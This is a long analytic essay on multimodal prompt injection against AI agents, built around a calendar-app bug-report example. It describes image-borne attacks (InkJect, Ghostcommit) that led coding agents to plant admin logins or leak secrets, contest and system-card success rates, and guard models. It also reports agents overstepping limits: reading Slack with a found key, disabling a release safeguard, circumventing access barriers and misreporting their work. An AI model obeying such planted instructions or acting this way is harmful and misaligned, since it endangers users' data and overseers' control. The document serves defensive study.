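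The lead over repeated text is about six cases, assuming each of the four workflows in this comparison had the benchmark's usual 12. In 30 of the benchmark's 108 cases, though, the instruction failed in the text alone and in the image alone but succeeded when placed in both, which is further evidence that combining them helps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image ties the instruction to what is currently on the screen, while the text makes it easy to act on.

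Combining inputs helped less in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, CVPR 2026), which tested attacks on several cooperating agents. The joint attack on image and text beat both single-input attacks in 13 of 15 settings, but its average lead over the better of the two was only about 2.5 points. In one setting with GPT-4o, it did 8.5 points worse than the image attack.

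Malicious inputs that reinforce one another are a problem for defences that compare inputs. *VENOMREC*, a study of recommender systems, found that agreement between modalities often weakens an attack on only one of them, but that an attacker who coordinates several can exploit the system's reliance on agreement. The attack corrupts the system during fine-tuning, so the results don't carry over directly to prompt injection. The same reasoning does apply to the bug report, where a screenshot that confirms the written description is weak evidence if the same stranger made both.

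### Harmless parts with a harmful whole

Suppose the maintainer installs one filter for text and another for images, and either can block the bug report. The text filter sees a request about a circled file. The image filter sees a screenshot with a circle on it. Whether the combination breaks the maintainer's policy depends on both:

| | Text asks the agent to explain the circled file | Text asks the agent to attach the circled file to its public reply |
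|---|---|---|
| Circle around an error log | Allowed | Allowed |
| Circle around the access keys | Allowed | Violation |

In symbols, call the text *A* and the screenshot *B*. Both filters pass their own input, but the policy *V* applies to the pair:

$$g_{\text{text}}(A)=\text{pass},\qquad g_{\text{image}}(B)=\text{pass},\qquad V(A,B)=\text{violation}$$

To stop the violation, the text filter would have to block every request to attach a circled file, even if the file is an error log. Or the image filter would have to block every screenshot with that circle, even when the user only wants an explanation. Tuning the filters can't solve this while they work independently. The harmless-looking pop-ups with hidden link destinations pose a similar problem, because their wording doesn't show where the button leads.

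Models often misjudge these combinations even when they receive both parts. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries. People had labelled each photograph, each query and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. One example pairs a picture of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Models were about 90% accurate when the photograph, the query and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20–55% accurate when only the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both the photograph and the query correctly.

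Failure to recognize the hazard is not the main cause of wrong safety verdicts, at least in the three models that *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) examined. They answered a question about the visible hazard correctly for 48–51 of 60 pairs of images, but gave the right safety verdicts for only 15–28. When a model wrongly judged an unsafe image to be safe, it had still identified the hazard in 61 of 78 cases.

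These attacks may succeed partly because developers built safety checks for one modality at a time. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) suggests this for image-editing systems, after finding that those from Google and OpenAI mainly checked the text of a request. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a model's safe behaviour can depend on shortcuts from a single modality. A model may therefore refuse a harmful request correctly without having understood how its inputs combine.

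Researchers have built tests for this kind of harm. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, calls it "composed harm" when none of the inputs is harmful alone. *UniSAFE* (2026) divides a harmful instruction between a picture and the accompanying text. Both test harmful requests, which are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. They show that models are bad at judging combinations of inputs, but not how often a stranger could exploit this to hijack an agent. An injection may also be harder to detect, because whether a request for a file is harmful depends on who made it as well as on which file it is.

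### The cost of checking inputs together

The obvious remedy is a guard model, a separate model that sees both the text and the image and checks an agent's inputs or proposed actions. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one called JudiAct, which can allow a request, add a warning, ask for clarification or refuse. Asking for clarification would suit the calendar agent, which could check with the maintainer before publishing a file.

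JudiAct's training data included sets of four cases, arranged like the table above. In one set, a damaged lifting sling is dangerous if the user wants to lift something with it, but not if the user wants to show it in a lesson. On risks that depend on the combination of image and request, JudiAct scored 52.74% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The small open model it was built from scored 5.97%, and a larger model from the same family scored 10.79%. However, JudiAct got the combined risk right for all four cases in only 39 of 120 sets.

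The median check took 4.47 seconds on a data-centre GPU. If the calendar agent took 20 actions, checking every one would add about a minute and a half. The two parts of a combined attack may also arrive many steps apart, so the guard has to keep earlier material and compare it with what comes later. An attacker can also try to deceive the guard, since it reads everything the stranger sent.

Labeling also takes a lot of human work. JudiAct's main training set contains 20,126 cases, each judged by at least two people. Even with the rules in front of them, the first two annotators chose the same action only 85.5% of the time across all the data.

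False alarms make a guarded system less useful. He et al. put several guards in front of the same model and measured how well it avoided harm and how useful its answers were. One guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, raised the average score on tests of harmful requests from 76.5% to 92.7%, but lowered the score on tests of useful help and judgement in context from 67.2% to 47.8%. JudiAct raised both scores, to 86.2% and 69.8%. A joint check therefore needn't make a system less useful, although this test involved single answers rather than an agent at work.

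Changing a model's instructions takes fewer resources but can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Palaskar and colleagues reworded Gemini 1.5's instructions, which cut its refusals of borderline queries from 62.4% to 10.4% but also cut its refusals of unsafe queries from 90.8% to 53.9%. Telling models to assess the image, the text and the combination in turn helped weaker models such as GPT-4o but made almost no difference to stronger ones.

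### When the inputs contradict each other

In the bug report, the screenshot shows a date, and only the narration mentions Auckland time. If the two seem to conflict, an agent that relies on the screenshot may fix the wrong thing, even with no attacker involved.

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a sentence, a picture and a sound, each about a different subject, and asked what the example was mainly about. Eight models chose the picture's subject in more than half of the 1,000 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the picture 72% of the time and the sentence 7%. The two exceptions, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, followed the sentence 52% of the time. Every model followed the sound in less than 21% of cases. When only two inputs conflicted, every model preferred the picture to the sentence or the sound, and the sentence to the sound.

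This seems to contradict *Render Before Reading*, in which models favoured typed instructions over instructions in an image, but the two studies asked different questions. Yan and colleagues asked models to describe the material, and a picture may be a natural answer to what something is "mainly about". *Render Before Reading* tested which of two commands models carried out. A model could well rely on the picture for facts and still follow the instructions in the text.

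*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) also found that models generally relied more on vision than on sound, and made little joint use of the two even on questions designed to require both. Training can make a model rely more on sound. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a model that received conflicting sounds and images followed the sound in 42.8% of cases. This rose to 61.3% after training on all four combinations of two sounds and two images, but only to 45.1% after training that covered the conflict in one direction.

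An attacker who wants to plant a false fact would therefore probably do better with an image than a recording. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang showed a similar effect in phone agents that shop within a price limit, where visual changes too slight for people to notice could override the price written on the screen.

Sound's low ranking does little to protect the maintainer from spoken instructions. In the AudioAgentSecurity tests, injected sounds hijacked voice agents in about half of trials, and there was no picture to contradict them. Yan and colleagues' percentages come from answers to multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often an agent would act on the wrong source.

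### From one agent to another

A developer can divide the bug report among several agents. One describes the screenshot, another summarises the recording, and a coordinating agent reads their reports and decides what to change. Zhou and colleagues studied a system of this kind, with a master agent and six specialists for tasks such as recognising objects and writing code. In simplified form, the coordinating agent's output is:

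$$o_{\text{parent}} = f\big(\Phi(o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_n)\big)$$

Each *o* on the right is a specialist's output, and Φ combines them. The original image doesn't appear in the expression. If the specialist misreads a tampered screenshot, the coordinating agent receives the mistake as text from another agent in the system and can't check it against the image.

An instruction can be passed on in the same way. Suppose the screenshot contains a forged notice that a security check must be removed, and the specialist tells the coordinating agent that "the check needs to be removed". The summary omits that a stranger wrote the notice. A filter that looks for suspicious text in images would find nothing at this stage, because the coordinating agent's input contains no image. Losing the source in this way follows from the design, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often it happens or whether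 labelling each summary with its source would help.

They measured how many agents went wrong together, using 5,984 questions about pictures. After attacks on the system's inputs, 58.8% of the errors were shared by several agents and 40.9% were confined to one. The split was more even after attacks on the messages between agents, with 49.8% shared and 48.6% confined to one.

Not all the shared errors are evidence of spread, because several agents may have received the same corrupted input and made the same mistake independently. That would also explain why attacks on inputs produced more shared errors than attacks on messages. The joint attack changed both the picture and the user's question, which a third party can't normally change. In one example, it replaced a question about which animal a woman was riding with one about the colour of her horse. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1-mini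 and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, were also old by the standards of December 2026.

A vote among the agents would be a poor safeguard. If three of them agree that the security check should be removed, but all three relied on the same screenshot or on one agent's description of it, the maintainer still has no evidence beyond the stranger's claim.

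## From what the agent perceives to code and actions

An agent that misinterprets a screenshot causes damage only when it acts on the error by editing a file, running a program or publishing something. The calendar agent can do all three within minutes of receiving the bug report. It can also make the same harmful edit without an attacker, so ordinary mistakes matter to its security too.

### From the screenshot to a release

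Suppose a stranger submits a screenshot to report that an event created late on the 14th shows up on the 15th. In one case, the stranger is honest but the screenshot is blurred, and the agent misreads the 15th as the 13th. In another, the screenshot is sharp but includes a forged notice that a login check must be removed.

| Stage | Blurred date | Forged notice | Effect outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
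| Reading the report | The agent believes the event moved to the 13th | The agent takes the notice for a project requirement | None |
| Planning | It decides that the app moves events back a day | It adds the login check to its list of changes | It opens files, which may contain passwords or keys |
| Writing code | It adds a day to every late event | It fixes the date and deletes the check | The project's files change |
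| Running the code | The tests use the wrong date calculation | The tests run without the check | The new code runs with the agent's permissions |
| Publishing | Users see late events two days late | Users get an app without the check | The code runs on other people's computers |

Catching either problem takes the least effort during planning. If the agent writes in its plan that the screenshot shows the 13th, the maintainer can correct it in seconds, before any file changes.

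Tests catch some of the errors that planning misses, but they are probably better at catching honest mistakes than attacks. A test that creates an event on the 14th and looks for it there would fail after the wrong fix, but it would pass if the date were fixed and the login check were gone. Agents also write tests, and a test based on the misread date might pass despite the wrong fix.

### Why code raises the stakes

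Code runs with the access of whoever starts it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that coding assistants can edit files, run commands and use the internet on a developer's behalf. The calendar agent could misuse this access without writing anything malicious, because running a project's tests executes whatever code the project already contains.

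*GitInject* (2026) examines agents in automated build pipelines, which test and package each proposed change to a project. These agents hold an access token for the project, can run commands and post public comments, and in some setups can start further jobs. The study covers pipelines where an outsider's contribution starts the agent before any maintainer has approved the contribution. If the maintainer connected the calendar agent this way, the stranger would choose both when it ran and what it read.

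The harness can also remove the user's last chance to object. Trail of Bits extracted data through Gemini CLI using a connector that approved every tool call by default, so the agent emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker without asking for confirmation. The user also had no preview of the altered image that the model received.

Code also outlasts the session that produced it. The login check stays deleted after the conversation is closed and the screenshot is gone from the model's input. The next agent to work on the calendar app will receive the altered file as existing project code, with nothing to connect the change to a stranger's picture.

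A reviewer may not make the connection either. Developers usually review a list of changed lines, and a fix for a time-zone bug can touch several files. The reviewer would have to notice that one of the changes had nothing to do with dates, then ask why the agent made it.

### Images that misled coding assistants

Two disclosures in July 2026 described attacks that used images to plant harmful code through coding assistants. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports the first, which the AI security company DeepKeep calls InkJect. The attacker hides instructions in an image in a public code repository. The user then asks an assistant to build a feature and points it to that repository.

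In one of DeepKeep's tests, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The assistant also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site's back end. It gave the developer no sign of the addition. DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible.

DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but Davison's report includes no reply from either company. It also gives no success rates, only a statement that they varied between models. The login system shows how serious a successful attack can be, but one chosen example can't show whether the attack usually works. DeepKeep also says that models followed instructions in images that they would have refused as text. That is plausible but hard to judge without figures for both images and text.

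The other disclosure, Ghostcommit, came from the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, as Hyrax (2026) reports. The researchers proposed a change to a software project that added an image containing instructions and a text file telling agents to rely on the image. The attack took effect only when an agent later did an ordinary task in the project. The agent followed the instructions in the image, read secret values from the developer's files and wrote them into the source code in disguised form. Review tools that handle only text could not read the image, and a human reviewer was unlikely to open it.

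Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same model behaved differently in different harnesses. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, but in Anthropic's Claude Code it refused and explained that taking secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested.

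Malwarebytes concludes that the tool and its permissions, not the model alone, make the attack possible. But the comparison doesn't show that the model is unimportant, since the model still produced the refusal. It may have done so because Claude Code gave it different instructions or presented the file as less authoritative.

The refusals may not carry over to InkJect either, because building a login system is normal work that a user might request, while copying secrets into source code is recognisable as theft. An agent that refuses obviously harmful actions could still add a feature its user didn't ask for.

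### When the screenshot is unclear

Coding agents often make mistakes with screenshots that contain no attack. In *Repository-Context-Guided Image Understanding for Agentic Software Development*, Yohena, Sota and colleagues (2026) planted 36 visual bugs in the editor for Scratch, a programming tool. The bugs included misspelt labels, swapped icons and wrong colours, and each came from a single source file. An agent running on GPT-5.4 received a screenshot and a vague description of the symptom. An attempt counted as a success if the agent changed only the correct file, even if the repair didn't work.

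The agent succeeded on 12 of the 36 bugs when given clear screenshots, and on 8 to 10 when the researchers had shrunk, re-enlarged and compressed the images. A difference of two to four bugs is small for a test with one run per condition. The model could read all the text in the clear screenshots, so most of its failures must have come later, when it had to work out which file was responsible.

A separate comparison that used only clear screenshots supports this. Yohena and colleagues added detail to the bug report step by step and ran the agent with and without the image.

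| Most specific detail in the report | Correct file without screenshot | Correct file with screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Something looks wrong | 3 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| Type of symptom | 9 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Name of the screen | 9 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Name of the component | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| Exact wrong and correct values | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 |

A screenshot helped when the description was vague but made no useful difference once the report named the component. If the maintainer knows which part of the calendar app draws the month view, adding that to the request may help more than asking the stranger for a sharper picture. It also makes the agent rely less on the stranger's evidence.

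The researchers also gave the agent five clean screenshots generated from the project's code. With these alongside the blurred image, the agent found the correct file for 13 to 15 bugs, more than with a clear screenshot alone. A single reference image, selected automatically for its similarity to the blurred one, gave no improvement. The clean images may contain the bug, since they come from the faulty version of the app. The method also works only for screens the developers know how to reproduce.

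These results come from one web application, one agent and one model, and the researchers planted the bugs. They do show that a competent agent can read a screenshot correctly and still edit the wrong file, with no attacker involved.

### Harm from an ordinary request

An agent can cause harm even when the screenshot is clear and the request is reasonable. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI laboratory.

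In *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (2026), Heaton describes developers who asked agents to make a change and show before-and-after pictures in a pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review). GitHub's command-line tool could put text into a pull request but could not attach an image, which a person would have done by dragging it into a browser. The agents, working in a terminal, created a public repository, uploaded the pictures there and linked to them from the private pull request. Some of the pictures showed customer billing records and an internal payments console.

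The developers saw the pictures they had requested and had little reason to check where the files were stored. In 93% of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, so a search of the company's own repositories would not have found it. Tools that scan for leaked passwords generally read text, so they would have missed a password in a picture.

The count of leaked images shows real harm on a large scale, which few laboratory studies of injection can do, but it doesn't measure how often agents made this mistake when someone asked for a screenshot. The calendar app's maintainer could cause a similar leak by asking for a picture of the repaired month view while their own appointments are on the screen.

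Ding, Zhai and colleagues tested this kind of failure systematically in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (April 2026). Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 desktop tasks with harmless-sounding instructions. In 159 of them, a danger such as a phishing site or a misleading pop-up is already on the screen. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by doing the task, for example by sending someone outside the company a document that contains confidential credentials.

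| System | Danger on the screen | Harm from doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, directed by GPT-5 | 93.1% | 92.2% |

The right-hand column gives better evidence of failures without an attacker, because many of the dangers already on the screen are traps that an attacker would have to set. Even in that column, some tasks involve fraud or harassment, and a malicious user could word a request just as innocently.

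These rates are higher than a user would see from a single attempt, because Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. But they required a concrete bad outcome, so visiting a phishing site without entering any details counted as safe. GPT-4o judged all but the pop-up tasks, and its judgments of Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed closely with those of human experts.

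Agents caused harm much less often when the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the harmful purpose openly. The models could apparently recognise the danger to some extent, but they depended on the wording of the request to do so. They also tended to refuse in the first few steps and rarely later, when the screen might show that something was wrong.

Dividing a task between models made this worse. In the last row of the table, GPT-5 split the task into smaller steps and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried them out. Sonnet might receive an instruction to attach a file but no information about who would get it. Even when the researchers gave Sonnet all the steps together, it could not infer the user's original request. Splitting a task can therefore hide the facts that make an action dangerous.

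### Doing more than the user asked

Newer models seem much better at avoiding these outcomes, although how much better depends on the test. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that unsafe computer use fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The main table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives different figures for misaligned outcomes, which are unintended results such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases.

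| Source and setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, no added protections | 22.0% | 2.4% | 89% |
| System card, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Launch post, second model reviews risky actions | 4.3% | 1.8% | 58% |

Different setups probably explain the gap between the two documents. For the launch post, OpenAI used a simple harness that also worked with other companies' models, and it warns in a footnote that a production harness can give different error rates. In that test, the rate was 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5.

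The confirmation policy tells the model when to stop and ask the user, and OpenAI applies it by default. The fall from 8.0% to 3.0% therefore reflects what users gained better than the fall from 22.0% to 2.4%. None of these rates represents everyday use, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions.

Asking for confirmation reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but did not reduce its rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. One possible reason is that an agent has to recognise a disclosure before it can ask about it. The agents behind PixelLeak, for example, seem to have treated publishing the screenshots as a technical step rather than a disclosure.

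To estimate misbehaviour in coding work, OpenAI replayed the final step of 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with another model imitating the results of tool calls. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI describes several of Astra's cases:

- Asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.
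- Asked to deploy an urgent change, it altered a safeguard that allowed releases only from reviewed code.
- Asked to set up an hourly helper to repair failing tests, it gave the helper far more permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions.

The hourly helper would keep running with those permissions after the session ended. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to eagerness to finish the task and to a loose reading of instructions that treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Serious flags were rare for both models, at 0.063% of tasks for Astra and 0.135% for Sol, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Some of its good behaviour might therefore not carry over to real work, though the improvement was about as large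 when OpenAI excluded those runs.

Agents may also treat an obstacle as a problem to solve. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way round barriers such as access-denied errors in 64% of test runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these barriers protected little of importance, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. An explicit limit seems to help. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

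### Telling a mistake from an attack

Suppose the maintainer discovers a week later that the calendar app has lost its login check. The log shows that the agent opened the bug report, viewed an image, edited two files, ran the tests successfully and proposed the change. The agent could have produced the same log by following a forged notice in the screenshot, by misreading a blurred label and editing the wrong function, or by removing the check because it made a test fail.

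Bayes' rule shows why such a log doesn't settle the question:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid \text{log})}{P(\text{mistake}\mid \text{log})}=\frac{P(\text{log}\mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{log}\mid \text{mistake})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{mistake})}$$

The last fraction is how common attacks are compared with mistakes, before anyone reads the log. The fraction before it measures how much better the log fits an attack than a mistake. If both would leave the same entries, that fraction is 1 and reading the log doesn't change the odds. As a hypothetical example, if one in 100 unexplained edits comes from an attack, the maintainer should still think there is a 1% chance of an attack after reading the log. Further evidence that is 50 times more likely under an attack than a mistake would raise the chance to about 34%. Since mistakes are probably much more common than attacks, a maintainer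 who sees only the log will usually blame a mistake and usually be right, but the attacks will go unrecognised.

The most useful evidence is the image, both as the stranger sent it and as the model received it after resizing, because a forged notice might be visible in only one version. For a recording, the equivalents are the original file, the sampled frames and any transcript. The maintainer also needs a record of who supplied each input.

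With those files, the maintainer can rerun the task in an isolated copy of the project and change one thing at a time. If the agent still deletes the login check when given a sharper image, but stops when the notice is covered, the notice is the likely cause. If a sharper image alone stops the deletion, the agent more likely misread the original. A clean screenshot generated from the project's code, like those Yohena and colleagues used, would give another comparison. Each version needs several runs because a model can act differently on identical input.

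A rerun can show that some text caused the action, but not that anyone intended it to. In the gerbil chatbot's case, a rerun would have traced the behaviour to a sample prompt that nobody had planted as an attack. To establish an attack, the maintainer would also need to consider whether the text had an innocent reason to be there and who would benefit. An unfamiliar administrator account is more suspicious than a date that is off by one. But agents sometimes take purposeful, alarming actions unprompted, as Astra did with the service's secret key, and a careful attacker could choose an action that looks like a mistake.

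The agent's written reasoning can help as well. Glow reproduced the screenshot leak in a laboratory, and the agent's recorded reasoning showed that it had created the public repository so that reviewers could see the images. OpenAI notes that a monitor that checks only actions may be unable to tell subtle, deliberate misbehaviour from an honest mistake, which is one reason to record the reasoning too. The agent's final report to the user is weaker evidence. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, sometimes by claiming to have done or checked things it hadn't.

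Much of this evidence is easy to lose. The stranger can delete or replace the screenshot on the project's public page, so the harness needs to save its own copy when the agent first opens the image.

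## How often attacks succeed, and how often they are tried

When a login check disappears from the calendar app, the odds that someone attacked the project depend on how often strangers plant instructions and how often the agent obeys them. In 2026, AI developers published detailed figures on how often agents obey, but the attempts are harder to count.

### Success after repeated attempts

A stranger whose first bug report fails can file another. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects the next, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

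$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker would have an 18% chance of success after 20 attempts and a 63% chance after 100.

Success rates against real agents can differ greatly from this formula's predictions. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Based on that rate, the formula predicts an 86% chance of success after ten attempts and near certainty long before 200. The reported rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

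The prediction fails because 17.8% is an average over several test scenarios, and some are much easier to attack than others. If scenario *i* has its own chance *p<sub>i</sub>*, the average over *n* scenarios is:

$$P_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A scenario that the attacker cannot break adds nothing to this sum, however many attempts the attacker makes. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, of which 11 is 78.6% and 8 is 57.1%. So the attacker probably failed in three scenarios on all 200 attempts, and the safeguards probably protected three more. If the other 11 had been equally easy to break, each attempt on them would have had a 22.7% chance of success, and the average across all 14 would have reached about 73% after ten attempts and then levelled off at 78.6%.

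The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has a more extreme example. With thinking on, 15 of 2,800 computer-use attempts against the model succeeded (0.54%). The attempts were divided equally among 14 scenarios, but all 15 successes were in the same one, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If all the scenarios had shared the same 0.54% success rate, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one success in 200 attempts.

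Attacks can therefore succeed often on one user's task even when the average success rate is low. The maintainer would want to know whether "fix the bug in this report" is such a task, and an average over other people's tasks doesn't show that.

### A public competition

The security firm Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, in which people tried to hijack AI agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

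An attack generally counted as successful only if it made the agent carry out a specified harmful action and left no sign of this in the agent's final reply. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment requirement because users mostly read the final reply, and the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long for anyone to check. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message made the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user had no reason to look further.

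A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply for concealment. Seven scenarios used only the program, so attacks there apparently did not have to stay hidden. In the other scenarios, requiring concealment lowers the success rate, because an attack counted as a failure if the agent took the action and then mentioned it.

Success rates also depend on which attacks are counted. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. An attacker who can test attacks privately and use only the promising ones would achieve something closer to the higher rate, while one who can't test them first would be closer to the lower.

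Unlike most strangers who attack an agent, attackers in the contest could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and say that they do not measure how often real attacks happen. The contest did not test attacks over several turns, though a stranger who files a bug report can also answer follow-up questions.

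For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts. Participants evidently weren't running out of ideas when the contest ended, so they would probably have found many more working attacks in a longer one.

Only eight of the 41 scenarios used screenshots, with text planted in places such as a sidebar or an advertisement on a mock web page. The other 33 gave the agent text from tools or code repositories, so the headline rates mostly reflect attacks delivered as text rather than images. The models were from 2025, and most ran with extended thinking off.

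### The developers' own figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed breakdown by type of task, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. For coding and computer use, both cards report tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. For browser use, Anthropic ran professional testers' attacks ten times each, in 129 environments for the July card and 110 for the September card.

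The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking. In each pair, the first figure is without safeguards and the second is with them.

| Card and model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| July, Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
| July, Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
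| September, Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.09% → 0% |
| September, Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 6.04% → 0.09% |
| September, Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.64% → 0% |

For coding and computer use, the safeguard is a set of probes that flag anything in the agent's tool results that looks like a planted instruction. The browser tests add a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic ran the browser tests on Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on, so the browser figures without safeguards don't describe the product as people use it.

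Opus 5 was clearly harder to hijack than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on all three kinds of task. But results on one test were a poor predictor of results on another. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. A month later, nearly 30% of browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded when safeguards were off.

The Decoder reported, based on the browser results with safeguards, that Opus 5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments, which is a very good result but a fairly small sample. If 2% of all such environments had a weakness, a random sample of 129 would still include none of them about 7% of the time.

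#### Who answered the request

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in coding tests without safeguards rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, although the model had not changed. The September tests included what Anthropic calls fallbacks, in which the product passes a request to the older Opus 4.8 if a classifier flags it as possible hacking. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the coding requests in the September test of Opus 5 and 95% of those in the test of Fable 5.1. The 9.26% rate for Fable 5.1 therefore almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

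A safeguard against one danger therefore increased another, because a user who chose the newer model for its resistance to injection would have got the older one when an attacker's text looked most like hacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic also corrected its earlier figures, because a change in the default settings meant that test runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In July, thinking seemed to make no useful difference to Opus 5 on computer-use tasks, where attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time with it and 0.39% without. The corrected September rates were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Anyone who had relied on the July card and turned thinking off to save money would have unknowingly made the agent easier to attack.

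#### A stronger attacker

Gray Swan then trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The coding scenarios were the same 40 as before.

| Model, with thinking | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
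| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker improved. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker, but it looked less safe against the new one.

The probes cut the attack success rate per attempt on Opus 5 by four-fifths, but every scenario that attackers could breach without the probes could still be breached with them. The probes are a large obstacle to an attacker who gets one try but hardly matter to one who gets 200. Whether they would protect the calendar app depends on how many bug reports the stranger can file before someone notices.

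Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used to test it. A real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair, but they are weaker when the victim uses a popular product, because the attacker can practise on it first. Even so, Anthropic will use this stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

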